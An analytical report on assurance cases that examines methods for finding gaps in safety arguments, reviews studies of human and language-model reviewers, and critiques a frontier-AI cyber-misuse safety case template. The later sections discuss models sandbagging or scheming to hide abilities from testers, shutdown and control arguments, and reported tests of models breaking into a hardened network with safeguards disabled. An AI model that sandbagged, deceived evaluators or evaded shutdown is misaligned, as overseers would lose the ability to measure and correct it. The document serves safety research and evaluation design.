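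The ranking should hold up under reasonable disagreement about the inputs. Suppose assessors put the premise about real errors between 0.50 and 0.80, the one about false alarms between 0.75 and 0.90, and the one about versions between 0.97 and 1. The first two ranges overlap, so the company can't be sure which of those premises is weaker, but it can be fairly confident that both need attention before the one about versions. If separate assessors of the same argument regularly disagreed about which premise was weakest, the ranking would depend more on who made the assessment than on the argument itself.

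## How well people and language models find gaps

Most of the evidence that these methods find real gaps comes from engineers describing their own work. The fullest account is from BlackBerry QNX, which certifies its operating system for use in cars and industrial equipment. Hobbs (2019), in *Experience with Assurance Case Preparation*, describes six assurance cases that the company prepared for it between 2010 and 2016. The company wrote each argument twice, in GSN for the auditors and as a Bayesian network to convince its own safety engineers. All six cases satisfied the auditors.

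For the 2018 certification, the engineers used eliminative induction and found more than 20 problems that the earlier cases had missed. They fixed some immediately, but others needed changes to working practices, so the company sent the certification body 13 formal requests. In each, it admitted a departure from the car-safety standard ISO 26262 and gave a plan to correct it.

Hobbs thinks the wording of the questions made much of the difference. The company requires programmers to publish the results of static analysis whenever they submit code for review. In earlier years somebody asked whether programmers followed this rule. They said yes, and a check of randomly chosen reviews found the same. In 2018 the question was whether they could think of a time when somebody hadn't followed it. Some had been uneasy for a while because programmers who revised their code during a review did not always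 publish new results, but they had thought this too minor to report as a safety concern.

In fault injection, testers deliberately cause errors in a running system to see how it copes. The engineers also could not rule out that these errors were unlike the random ones that occur in the field. The planted errors in the code-review case may likewise differ from real ones.

Hobbs admits that an ordinary audit could have found each of the problems he describes. Nobody ran one for comparison, and by 2018 the company had six earlier cases to learn from, so a seventh review might have found something new with any method. The static analysis example still suggests that the method helped, because the programmers already knew about the problem and earlier questions about the same rule had not revealed it. Hobbs doesn't report how long the work took or how many problems the earlier cases had found.

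### What practitioners report

*How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* covers more organisations in less detail. The researchers interviewed 19 people with an average of 16 years in assurance work. All 19 had used some form of review, 12 had used defeaters and nine had used checklists. Only five described checking an argument step by step to see whether the premises support each conclusion, which is the kind of review most likely to expose an unstated inference.

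Interviewees who had used defeaters generally found them valuable. One recalled that an organisation's first attempt uncovered about 25 new problems, roughly half of them hard to fix. Because the interviews are anonymous, accounts like this may describe work that has also been published, so it is safer not to count them as separate evidence. The same interviewees complained that they had no rule for when to stop looking for defeaters. Some also worried that leaving resolved defeaters in a finished case would invite criticism from readers who didn't know the method.

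Methods that produce a number were much less popular:

| Experience of quantitative methods | Negative | Positive | No opinion or unclear | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Had not heard of them | 1 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Knew of them but had not used them on a real system | 11 | 0 | 2 | 13 |
| Had used them on a real system | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Unclear | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 13 | 1 | 5 | 19 |

Two people reported using such a method on a real system, and neither was among the 13 critics. The critics' views are therefore better evidence of why engineers avoid these methods than of how well the methods work. Their main complaint was that nobody has shown the numbers to be trustworthy, and Graydon and Holloway reached the same conclusion by experiment. Other critics doubted that people could turn engineering judgement into reliable inputs, or expected trouble explaining a figure such as 86% to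 a regulator.

The researchers recruited participants from their own professional networks. One of the researchers, Diemert, had used eliminative argumentation and co-written papers about it, so users of defeaters may be overrepresented. Seventeen of the 19 participants said that assessing confidence had helped their projects, but the researchers did not measure how many gaps anyone found. In *Confidence in Dynamic Assurance Cases*, Diemert (2026) still describes knowledge about the use of these methods as limited.

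### Two reviewers and three safety cases

Greenwell, Knight and colleagues, in *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*, counted flaws in real arguments. They chose three public safety cases that people without specialist knowledge could follow. Two of the researchers read each one separately, marked any reasoning they thought faulty, then met to agree on which marks were justified. The column for flaws found by both follows from their totals:

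| Safety case | Reviewer A | Reviewer B | Found by both | Different flaws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reducing the vertical distance between aircraft over Europe | 15 | 18 | 4 | 29 |
| Storing radioactive waste in Swiss clay | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Managing air traffic across European airspace | 10 | 8 | 4 | 14 |
| Total | 27 | 26 | 8 | 45 |

Reviewer A had marked a third flaw in the waste case, which the two later agreed was sound reasoning.

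Many of the flaws were premises that did not bear on the claim above them. In the first case, the claim that the design of flight crew training was valid had four premises. Three of these were only that somebody had specified various parts of the training, which doesn't show that the design was valid. In the airspace case, both reviewers noticed that an argument made region by region did not cover what happens when an aircraft passes from one region's controllers to the next. The argument was a decomposition that lacked the side-claim that the whole has the property if every part does.

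Only eight of the 45 flaws were found by both reviewers. The overlap was small partly because the first safety case repeated one weak inference many times, and reviewer A stopped marking it after the first few instances while reviewer B marked every one. But the reviewers also found 13 flaws of other types in that case between them, and none of those was found by both.

This overlap offers a rough way to estimate how many flaws both of them missed. Ecologists use the same reasoning to count fish in a lake. They mark the fish from one catch, release them, and see what share of a second catch is marked. Reviewer A had found 8 of reviewer B's 26 flaws. If that is also the share of all flaws that reviewer A found, the total is:

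27 × 26 / 8 ≈ 88

That would leave about 43 flaws that neither reviewer saw. Without the repeated inference, the estimate is about 60 flaws, 31 or 32 of them unseen. On either calculation, two careful reviewers together found only about half of the flaws.

The estimate assumes that the reviewers searched independently and that every flaw was equally easy to spot, and either assumption could be wrong. The true total is higher if some flaws are obvious to everyone, and lower if the reviewers tended to notice different things, as they may have, since reviewer A had more training in logic. It still seems fairly safe to conclude that one reader finding nothing wrong, as reviewer B did with the waste case, provides little assurance.

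Two of the three safety cases were preliminary, and the reviewers judged only the reasoning, so nobody knows whether any of the flaws made a system less safe. Greenwell and colleagues used their findings to compile a list of 33 common fallacies for reviewers. They planned controlled trials in which only some of the students and engineers would have the list.

### The Nimrod aircraft

The safety case for the RAF Nimrod failed in two ways, and better gap-finding would have helped more with the first. The case listed the hazard that destroyed the aircraft but did not mark it as an open doubt, as an eliminative argument would have. People also accepted the case with many other risks still open, so marking one more might not have changed their minds.

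The lack of fire suppression, which the safety case did not address, is a better test because someone who started from "the aircraft burned" and worked backwards could plausibly have raised it. Hobbs cites Haddon-Cave's 2009 review of the accident as a warning about confirmation bias. The review supports that warning, but it can't show how often another method would have succeeded, because investigators know where to look after an accident.

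### Early tests of language models

If two people find different flaws, a cheap third reader could be useful, and several groups have tried using language models for this. In *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases*, Shahandashti, Belle and colleagues (2023) first tested OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo on eliminative argumentation with 22 questions, such as which types of defeater exist. Two researchers rated the answers from 1 (totally correct) to 5 (incorrect), and the average was 1.40. This showed that the model could explain the notation and invent simple examples, but the researchers had not yet given it a real argument to examine.

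In *Using GPT-4 Turbo To Automatically Identify Defeaters In Assurance Cases*, Shahandashti, Belle and colleagues used nine argument fragments in their experiment. Eight came from a 509-node argument about the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator at CERN. Millet, Diemert and colleagues wrote that argument to show that the collider's protection system works. The ninth fragment came from a Canadian air traffic control case about duplicate aircraft codes.

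The researchers removed the defeaters (doubts about a claim) from each fragment and gave the model the rest as text, with the rules of the notation and an instruction to work step by step. The nine fragments had 20 defeaters in all. One fragment claimed that one subsystem would signal another to dump the particle beam in under 100 microseconds. The original fragment listed four defeaters for this claim, including a damaged signal loop and a power failure.

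Some prompts also included a worked example about a light bulb, background on the system, or both. The researchers used automated scores to compare the model's defeaters with the originals, with 1 being a perfect match. Two people with at least two years' experience with the notation then rated how reasonable the model's defeaters were, from 1 (totally reasonable) to 5 (unreasonable).

| What the prompt included | Similarity of wording | Similarity of meaning | Average human rating |
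|---|---|---|---|
| Neither example nor background | 0.57 | 0.63 | 4.72 |
| Example only | 0.56 | 0.64 | 2.94 |
| Background only | 0.39 | 0.57 | 4.00 |
| Example and background | 0.49 | 0.60 | 3.89 |

People rated the best set-up "moderately reasonable", and adding background to it lowered the rating. Automatic similarity scores can be misleading, because a defeater can share most of its words with the right answer and still miss the point. The top two rows have almost identical similarity scores, yet people thought one set of defeaters close to worthless and the other fairly sensible.

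Shahandashti and colleagues don't report how many of the 20 known defeaters the model found, or how many of its other suggestions were valid. They also warn that some of the material may have been in the model's training data, because both arguments appeared in 2023. They had rewritten the fragments in a new format, which reduces this risk but doesn't remove it.

A deeper problem is that all 20 defeaters describe ways for equipment or procedures to fail, such as a lost power connection or a communications error. A model that lists these is doing useful hazard analysis, but it may be no better at noticing that a test record fails to support the claim above it. *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner, 2026) relays a similar criticism that Graydon made in 2025, that researchers had begun to use "defeater" for hazards and failure conditions, which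 are different from flaws in logic.

GPT-4 Turbo dates from 2023, and far more capable models have since replaced it. Its scores are therefore weak evidence of what a current model would find. Anyone who tests a current model will still face the same questions about scoring, leaked examples and what counts as a gap.

### Doubts that engineers adopted

Viger (2025), in *AI-Supported Eliminative Argumentation*, reports a larger trial of the same idea. A language model (not named in the slides) generated 171 defeaters for two industrial cases: the CERN argument and one for adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car at a safe distance from the vehicle ahead. Three reviewers checked whether each defeater gave concrete information about what was wrong, where in the argument it was wrong and why it mattered. About 52% did all three. Only about 5% were too irrelevant or incoherent to repair.

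Eight practitioners then used the model while working on assurance cases. They added about 32% of its suggestions to their arguments and found it especially useful as a check after their own first pass. Only people found about 23% of the defeaters, and only the model found about 30%. If these are shares of all distinct defeaters in the trial, both found the remaining 47% or so.

These are the most encouraging results for language models so far. Engineers thought many of the suggestions were worth recording, though Viger does not report how many were correct. The trial also did not have a second person do the same task. Of the 45 flaws that Greenwell and colleagues' two reviewers found, 37 were found by only one of them, so another human reader might have added as many new doubts as the model, at greater cost.

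Rohlinger and colleagues re-examined the scores for the 171 defeaters and found that the two reviewers they compared often disagreed. The reviewers had scored each part of a defeater as 0 (missing), 1 (generic) or 2 (specific and reasonable). One defeater was that nobody had analysed the inner workings of the car's radar and machine learning system. It scored 1 for what was wrong, 0 for where and 2 for why.

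The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which allows for agreement by chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of defeaters on which the reviewers agreed, and pₑ is the share expected if each had assigned their scores in the same proportions but at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

| Part of the defeater | Cruise control | CERN |
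|---|---|---|
| What is wrong | 0.38 | 0.17 |
| Where it applies | 0.44 | 0.33 |
| Why it matters | −0.02 | 0.15 |

For the cruise control case, the reviewers agreed on why a defeater mattered in 42 of 75 instances, or 56%. Both gave most defeaters the top score, so chance alone would have produced about 57% agreement. The low kappa means that one reviewer's score was almost no help in predicting the other's, which makes any percentage based on such scores less certain, but it doesn't mean that the defeaters were bad.

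Rohlinger and colleagues' solution is a program that scores defeaters automatically. They trained it on defeaters that the two reviewers had agreed about and report an average F1 score of 0.84, where 1 would mean it matched the human labels perfectly. "Consistent" would describe the scoring better than their word, "objective", because the program learns which defeaters people have called specific and reasonable, and those can still be mistaken. The defeaters that the reviewers agreed about were probably also easier to judge, so the program may be least reliable on the harder ones, where people most need help.

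### False alarms and the appearance of thoroughness

Viger argues that a model's mistakes are fairly harmless when it is used to raise doubts, because a false doubt only makes engineers more cautious than they need to be, whereas a false answer to a safety question creates false confidence. This seems right for a single doubt that somebody reads and rejects. People raise false alarms too. Hobbs says that QNX's engineers dismissed most of the many possible problems they raised, but still considers the exercise worthwhile.

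If each defeater took ten minutes to assess, 171 of them would take more than 28 hours, and engineers who had rejected the last dozen might skim one that mattered. A model can produce another 171 in minutes, so the limit becomes how much time people have to judge them.

A long list of answered doubts can also create the false confidence that Viger hopes to avoid. Suppose a team has resolved 18 of 20 doubts about a claim, for a Baconian score of 18|20. A model then suggests 50 more, which the team easily dismisses. The score becomes 68|70, and the case looks more thorough although the same two doubts remain open. This kind of "defeater hacking" could happen without anyone intending to mislead. Reviewers who see 70 recorded doubts may reasonably assume that the list already covers everything important, and stop looking for more.

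That assumption would be risky because a model's omissions are hard to see. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) describes the coverage of language-model methods as limited and notes that they still depend on human judgement. The risk is greater if a company uses one model both to draft an argument and to attack it, because whatever led the model to omit a premise could also stop it from noticing the omission. Asking people to write their own list of gaps before they see the model's would at least keep the two searches separate and show how far they overlap.

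### What a fair test would need

None of these studies compares reviewers who use a method with similar reviewers who spend the same time without it. This is the most serious omission, because people tend to find problems when they look at an argument again, so extra attention alone could explain many of the results. QNX's engineers and the eight practitioners in Viger's trial, for example, all took another look at an argument.

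A fair test might give the same assurance case to perhaps 40 engineers, assigned at random to ordinary review, eliminative argumentation, or review with a language model's suggestions. Every group would have the same number of hours. Judges who didn't know which group had raised a doubt would then decide whether it was valid. They would need to agree far better than the reviewers of the 171 defeaters did, which probably means settling in advance what counts as a gap. The results should include the valid doubts, the false alarms, and the time spent on false alarms. *LLMs as Judges* (2025) reports that no earlier work had used language models to automate the review of assurance cases, so the experiment would have almost no earlier work to build on for that group.

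Even this design would not count the gaps that everyone missed. Researchers could plant gaps in a sound argument, by deleting side-claims or swapping in evidence about an older version of the system, and measure what share each group found. But like the planted errors in the code-review case, these might be easier to find than real ones, partly because somebody has already thought of any side-claim that was deleted.

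The alternative is to wait until a system with an assurance case fails, or an engineer discovers a serious fault in it, and then check whether the argument had stated the premise that turned out to be false. Over enough systems, this would show how often a method leaves out a premise that matters. It would take years, and companies would have to share records that they usually keep confidential.

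## A cyber-misuse safety case examined premise by premise

At least one published argument about frontier AI is detailed enough to examine with the whole method. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) sets out how a developer could argue that a model is too weak at hacking to pose an unacceptable cyber risk. This is an inability argument, so it has to hold even if someone removes the model's safeguards. The model is hypothetical, and a real developer would have to supply the evidence. But the template includes side-claims and eight defeaters, so a reader can see what the argument depends on.

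### From the top claim to a test score

The top claim is that deploying the system poses no unacceptable cyber risk. Goemans and colleagues set no numerical threshold for "unacceptable" because they think nobody can yet reliably compare test results with one. They then split the claim into two subclaims. The first is that the model would not "uplift" attackers in conventional attacks in any realistic setting, and the second is that it poses no risk of novel attacks.

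The template ranks attackers in seven tiers, from a non-technical novice to a well-resourced nation state, and a model "uplifts" an attacker only if it lets them perform like someone from a higher tier. In the main example, a "technical non-expert", such as a data analyst with up to $1,000 and several weeks to spend, uses the model to find and exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure. The next tier up is the "cybersecurity apprentice", who has one to three years of professional experience.

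For conventional attacks, a developer would argue in five steps:

1. List the ways an attacker could use the model, and test at least the easiest. If the model can't help with those, it is unlikely to be dangerous elsewhere.
2. Choose proxy tasks that stand in for real attacks, and work out what score each tier of attacker would get. The template uses capture-the-flag exercises, in which the solver has to find a string hidden in a target system.
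3. Decide how to run the tests, for instance with the model working alone or with a person helping it.
4. Show that the model scored no higher than the apprentice baseline.
5. Show that the testers brought out the model's full ability. They must not have tried too weakly, and the model must not have underperformed on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging.

A model that exactly matches the apprentice baseline would pass step 4, even though it might raise a non-expert to apprentice level, which counts as uplift. The developer can close this small gap by requiring a score clearly below the baseline.

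Developers can't test for an attack that nobody has imagined, so the branch on novel attacks needs different evidence. The developer would show that it monitors for such attacks, has a procedure for revising the safety case, and can take the model offline quickly. But this evidence doesn't support the claim above it, that the model poses no risk of a novel attack, because monitoring and shutdown can only limit the harm from one.

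### Recorded doubts and untested assumptions

Goemans and colleagues attach their eight defeaters to four parts of the argument:

| Part of the argument | Doubt | Response they suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Novel attacks | Harm may come faster than monitoring can catch it. | None worked out |
| Novel attacks | Developers have strong incentives not to shut a model down. | None worked out |
| List of attacks | Some attack methods may be secret for reasons of national security. | Work with national cybersecurity authorities. |
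| Proxy tasks | Evaluators may choose tasks that the model does badly on. | Ask outsiders to validate the tasks, or follow a standard. |
| Proxy tasks | Combined scores may miss abilities that matter together. | The same |
| Bringing out ability | People who find ways to improve a model may keep them secret. | Set cautious thresholds. |
| Bringing out ability | Attackers may have better training data than the testers. | Set cautious thresholds. |
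| Bringing out ability | A scheming model, which deceives its testers, may hide its skills even after further training. | Watch for sudden jumps in ability between models. |

The template also includes three side-claims as assumptions, without evidence. Each is a claim that a list is complete, but two of those lists are incomplete by the template's own definitions.

One assumption is that conventional and novel attacks together cover every attack. Goemans and colleagues call this logically true because the two are opposites. But they define conventional attacks as using techniques that are "well-understood and currently observed", and novel attacks as using currently unknown methods. A technique that researchers have published but no attacker has used fits neither definition. The developer could define "novel" as everything that isn't conventional, though the monitoring branch would then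 have to cover more attacks.

The assumption about elicitation has the same fault. Under this assumption, a test can understate a model's ability only if the elicitation was too weak or the model was sandbagging. The template defines elicitation as too weak only if it falls short of what the testers could reasonably have foreseen an attacker doing. If someone invents an unforeseeable way to improve the model a year later, the test will have understated the model's ability even if the elicitation met that standard and the model was not sandbagging.

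The remaining assumption is that whether the proxy tasks are adequate depends only on the choice of tasks and the score thresholds. This assumption is hard to refute with a counterexample, because almost any fault in a task can count as a fault in choosing it. That also makes it less informative, since it doesn't tell a reviewer which faults to look for.

### Seven days to take a model offline

In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues applied Assurance 2.0 to this template. They expanded part of the branch on novel attacks, inventing the details to illustrate the method, and they don't present the result as a strong argument. The claim they examine most closely is that a developer needs at most seven days to detect a new type of attack and take the model offline. It has three sub-claims:

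- Monitoring detects every novel attack within one day.
- The developer updates the safety case within five days of detecting one.
- The developer takes the model offline within one day of the top claim becoming false.

These add up to seven days only if no time passes between steps, so the argument includes a side-claim that the steps follow one another without delay. If the developer completes every step on time but the updated safety case waits two days for a meeting, all three sub-claims are true, yet the shutdown takes nine days.

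Barrett and colleagues attach two defeaters. One challenges the evidence about monitoring, because some novel attacks that didn't involve AI went undetected for many weeks. The other concerns shutdown, where the evidence is a successful test of the emergency protocol, with a side-claim that the test resembles real conditions. But decision makers under pressure to keep a model online may not follow the protocol. If this doubt proves correct, Barrett and colleagues suggest giving an independent authority oversight of shutdown decisions.

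Barrett and colleagues think the doubt about monitoring is probably correct. To show how Assurance 2.0 would handle it, they assume that only a minor residual doubt remains, about how soon monitoring detects an attack, not whether it does. They then set that doubt aside and weigh the rest of the evidence. This doesn't work here because the claim is mainly that detection happens within one day, and evidence that monitoring eventually detects every attack would not support it.

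The method also requires engineers to assess the risk of any residual doubt before accepting it. Barrett and colleagues point out that this is close to impossible here, since nobody can estimate the harm from an attack they can't describe. They suggest more emphasis on resilience, the ability to withstand and recover from attacks of any kind. That seems sensible, but it would require evidence about the targets of an attack, which a model developer may not have.

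We can find more premises by looking for situations in which the sub-claims are true but the conclusion doesn't help. One such premise is that the developer knows its own model was involved, since otherwise it has no reason to shut that model down. Finding this out can take time. *Cyberattack on British government was AI-enabled, Prime Minister says* (Martin, 2026) reports on an attack on Britain's Department for Work and Pensions in late November 2026. Four days later, the prime minister said that attackers had used AI, but he didn't say whether it had helped human hackers or acted alone. *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* (IBTimes UK, 2026) adds that the government had not publicly named the tools. Officials may have known more than they said, but a developer outside the investigation would have had little to act on.

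The safety case also requires that taking the model offline stops the harm. Doing so won't stop malicious software already running on other people's computers, and as Goemans and colleagues note, a developer can't recall an openly released model.

A third gap lies between this part of the argument and the claim in the adjacent part that a novel AI-enabled attack won't cause more than $1 billion of harm in seven days. The support for that claim is that no past novel attack caused that much harm in the seven days after its detection. But the developer's seven days include the time before detection, so the comparison omits any harm done in that period. If attacks can go unnoticed for weeks, most of the harm might occur before detection.

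Diagramming the argument also suggests an improvement to the plan. Updating the safety case takes five of the seven days. A developer could cut the total to about two days by suspending the model as soon as it detected an attack and updating the safety case afterwards, though it would sometimes suspend the model for a false alarm.

### Confidence in the seven components

Barrett and colleagues then assign invented numbers to this part of the argument. Each sub-claim has one figure for how well the evidence supports it and another for its side-claim.

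| Claim | Confidence from evidence | Confidence in side-claim |
|---|---|---|
| Detection within one day | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Updated safety case within five days | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Shutdown within one day | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| All three follow without delay | — | 0.8 |

The seven doubts add up to 1.5, so the sum-of-doubts bound is zero. Multiplying the seven figures gives about 0.17. Barrett and colleagues suppose that refuting the defeater about monitoring would raise the 0.6 to 0.85, which would raise the product to 0.25. Refuting the defeater about shutdown would raise the figure for that evidence from 0.8 to 0.9, and the product to only 0.20. Barrett and colleagues base their score for ordering defeaters partly on this difference. Refuting both would raise the product to only 0.28, because the defeaters affect two of the seven components and most of the others are also well short of certain.

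As in the code-review case, 95% confidence overall would require about 99.3% confidence in each of the seven components, on either calculation. Barrett and colleagues doubt that anyone could reach this level for claims about how executives or attackers will behave. If a complete safety case had 50 necessary components, the sum-of-doubts bound would require 99.9% confidence in each.

Their derivation is wrong about when the bound is exact. They write that the chance of at least one premise being false equals the sum of the doubts if the doubts are independent, but it equals the sum only if no two premises can be false together. For independent doubts of 0.4 and 0.2, the chance that at least one premise is false is 0.4 + 0.2 − (0.4 × 0.2) = 0.52, not 0.6. The seven doubts here add up to more than 1, so at least two of the premises can be false together. If the doubts are independent, the chance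 that all seven premises are true is 0.17, and the chance that at least one is false is 0.83.

Barrett and colleagues also list independence among the assumptions behind the sum-of-doubts bound, although only the product needs it. They give a good reason to expect dependence, since the same team and budget might support monitoring, revision and shutdown. That makes the product, 0.17, unreliable, but dependence can't raise confidence that all seven components hold above 0.6, the lowest figure for any one of them.

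### A panel of fifty simulated experts

Invented figures can illustrate a calculation, but a real safety case needs sourced estimates, and the Delphi method is a standard way to get them from experts. Each expert gives an estimate, sees a summary of what the others said, and may revise it in the next round. Barrett and colleagues had no access to a human panel, so they used 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. They gave the copies 40 different roles, such as technology futurist and macroeconomist, and used some roles twice.

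The panel ran for up to five rounds and stopped early if the standard deviation of the estimates fell below 10 percentage points. The final average gave more weight to copies whose answers had varied less between rounds, so a copy that kept repeating the same wrong answer would gain influence.

Barrett and colleagues tested the panel on 100 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, a forecasting website. The questions appeared after 1 December 2023, and the model's training data ended in October 2023, so it should not have seen the answers. They report that the panel was better calibrated than Metaculus's human forecasters. A forecaster is well calibrated if, for example, events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. The humans had an advantage because the comparison used their last forecasts before each question closed, when they could have had six months' more news.

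Calibration alone doesn't show that the panel could tell likely events from unlikely ones. If 40 of the 100 events happened, somebody who answered "40%" every time would be perfectly calibrated without knowing anything about any particular question. The panel did give less extreme answers than the humans. A hundred questions is also a small sample for measuring calibration, since ten probability bands would hold only about ten questions each. Barrett and colleagues found that the panel was wrong more often when its members disagreed. That would make disagreement a useful warning sign, but the result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.053).

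The researchers then asked the panel how likely each of the template's eight defeaters was to prove correct. The estimates were between 62% and 73% for seven of them, and 19% for the doubt about scheming models. When the researchers ran the whole procedure ten times, the standard deviation for each estimate was between four and seven percentage points. That measures how repeatable the answers are, but a model with a fixed misconception would repeat it just as reliably, and 50 copies of one model probably share most of their misconceptions.

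A deeper problem is that nobody can tell what most of these percentages refer to. The panel gave 67% to one doubt, that developers have incentives not to shut a model down. As a general statement this seems almost certain, since a developer loses revenue when its model is offline. If it means that a developer would refuse to shut down a model that was causing serious harm, the probability depends on the developer, the harm and who else could order a shutdown. Nobody could score the panel on its 67%, because the doubt lacks the date and the rule for deciding the answer that a Metaculus question has. An assessor could instead ask something checkable, such as whether this developer will take the model offline within a day in an unannounced drill next year.

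The panel's estimates shouldn't decide anything about a real system, because the panel was judging a template with no system behind it. Taken at face value, the estimates would be damning, since the doubt about attackers' training data has a 73% chance of being correct, which leaves at most a 27% chance that all eight doubts are mistaken. Barrett and colleagues expect developers to fix most of these problems as they fill in the template. They also expect human experts to remain on such panels for now.

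Later studies use stronger models and add human checks. For *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), researchers recruited nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts they approached. They also had Claude Sonnet 4.5 estimate thousands of values using five expert personas, and one human expert checked its uplift estimates for implausible ones. This check can catch absurd figures but may miss plausible ones that are wrong.

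*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, describes simulated experts as promising because their risk estimates have correlated highly with those of human experts or known answers, but adds that forecasting benchmarks don't yet cover the technical questions that matter most for AI risk. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) cites an earlier experiment in which simulated panels agreed only moderately with humans and showed a positive bias. Correlation could be enough for ranking premises, since a panel that always guesses 20 points too high still puts them in the right order, but it isn't enough for deciding whether a premise has reached 99.3%.

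### The inability premise in 2026

Barrett and colleagues (2025) thought an inability argument might be adequate for the frontier models of the time. They relied partly on the developer Anthropic's own risk classification, which placed then-current systems at level 2 of a five-level scale. Level 2 covers models that show early signs of dangerous capabilities, but these are too unreliable to be useful or offer nothing beyond what a search engine provides.

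By the end of 2026 that reasoning no longer worked for the strongest models. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had built Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong security and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the two OpenAI models took over the network in every completed run, without human help. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. Both figures are well below the several weeks and $1,000 that the template gives its non-expert.

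AISI had disabled the models' cyber safeguards, which limits what the result can show about the public versions. But testing without safeguards is right for an inability argument, because the claim is about what the model can do without them.

Other features of the test do limit the conclusion. According to Help Net Security, the network had automated protection but no human defenders, one important Windows security feature was off, and a badly configured router gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. AISI did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker, and it tested them on a small company network rather than critical national infrastructure. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's cybersecurity agency, cautioned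 that the result doesn't prove AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation.

In Assurance 2.0 terms, the test is therefore a strong defeater that leaves the claim about conventional attacks unsupported but doesn't prove it false. To restore the claim, a developer would have to explain why a model that can take over such a network on its own couldn't help a data analyst do something similar, and a convincing explanation is hard to think of.

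GPT-5.6 Sol's failures don't establish an inability argument for that model either, because a failed attempt sets only a lower limit on what a model can do. AISI calls its findings on the Astra models "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026), and thinks that better tools, larger budgets or human guidance could improve on them. Expert forecasts add little support. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had spent five months building the network and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. A developer that made the same forecast in its safety case would have been wrong within the year.

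The test also makes the template's two branches harder to tell apart. The models ran experiments, built their own tools and devised new techniques to break in, which AISI had not seen on its earlier ranges. In 2024, Goemans and colleagues described AI systems that attack on their own as speculative and left them to later work. A developer would now have to decide whether techniques that a model devises count as conventional, in which case testers have to look for them in advance, or novel, in which case monitoring has to catch them afterwards.

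Attacks outside the laboratory point to another weak premise. IBTimes UK reports that the NCSC has seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026. The attackers exploited known weaknesses, and the tools gave them no capability that ordinary attackers lack. Attacks became faster, more persistent and cheaper, but these changes are not uplift under the template's definition.

Suppose a criminal breaks into 1% of the companies they attack. With time for ten attempts a month, they succeed about once every ten months. If a model lets them make 1,000 attempts a month, they can expect ten successes in that time. The harm is 100 times greater, although the criminal is still in the same tier. The claim that the model doesn't uplift attackers could therefore be true while the top claim is false. Goemans and colleagues recognised that their definition left out the scale and frequency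 of attacks, but didn't record this as a defeater in the template.

A developer that wants to release a model as capable as GPT-6.2 Astra has to argue from its safeguards instead, which makes the case a control argument. The template has no branch for control arguments, so the developer would need new claims about how well the safeguards block dangerous requests, how easily attackers can bypass them, and whether anyone could steal the model and remove its safeguards.

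## How far other frontier AI safety cases use these methods

Most other published safety cases for frontier AI are also outlines for hypothetical systems, and they use different parts of the method. Balesni and colleagues (2024) suggested that a developer could argue that a model can't scheme, meaning secretly pursue its own goals, that it couldn't do serious harm by scheming, or that control measures would stop it. For each argument, they described tests that could provide evidence and the assumptions it relied on, and they concluded that nobody could yet be confident of many of these assumptions. Anthropic's *Three Sketches of ASL-4 Safety Case Components* (2024), which concerns the fourth level of the company's risk scale, describes its contents as sketches of an argument's structure and says a full case could run to hundreds of pages.

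Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*, begin with the setting in which people use a model. BIG stands for "balanced, integrated and grounded". Their GSN diagram links arguments about ethics, the whole system around the model, and single-purpose and general-purpose models separately, and they want engineers to keep these arguments connected. For example, a hospital system that advises on sepsis might recommend a drug that raises blood pressure for a patient whose blood pressure is already high. Developers can train a model to avoid this mistake only if somebody with clinical knowledge has identified it.

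Two companies have gone beyond hypothetical systems. Anthropic's pilot sabotage risk report (2025) covered Claude Opus 4, a model already in use. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (2026), OpenAI said that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. The company treats full safety cases as an aspiration, because each new level of capability brings complexity that aviation and nuclear engineers don't face.

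In the table, a dash marks a point that remains unconfirmed, so it doesn't mean that the feature is missing.

| Case | Notation or form | Assumptions and defeaters | Confidence | Outside review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clymer and colleagues' framework (2024) | Four types of argument | Concedes that red teams may miss attack strategies | General ratings of how strong each type can be | No real system to review |
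| Cyber template (2024) | CAE | Three assumptions, eight defeaters | Invented figures, added later by Barrett and colleagues | No real system to review |
| Balesni and colleagues' scheming case (2024) | Three arguments based on tests | Assumptions listed for each argument | Many assumptions judged not yet secure | No real system to review |
| Anthropic's ASL-4 sketches (2024) | Outlines of an argument | — | Ideally, a limit on the probability of catastrophe | No real system to review |
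| The BIG argument (2025) | GSN | Assumptions appear in the ethics and system arguments | — | Independent audits count as evidence |
| Anthropic's pilot risk report (2025) | Written claims about one model | — | Risk judged very low but not negligible | By METR, which tests AI models |
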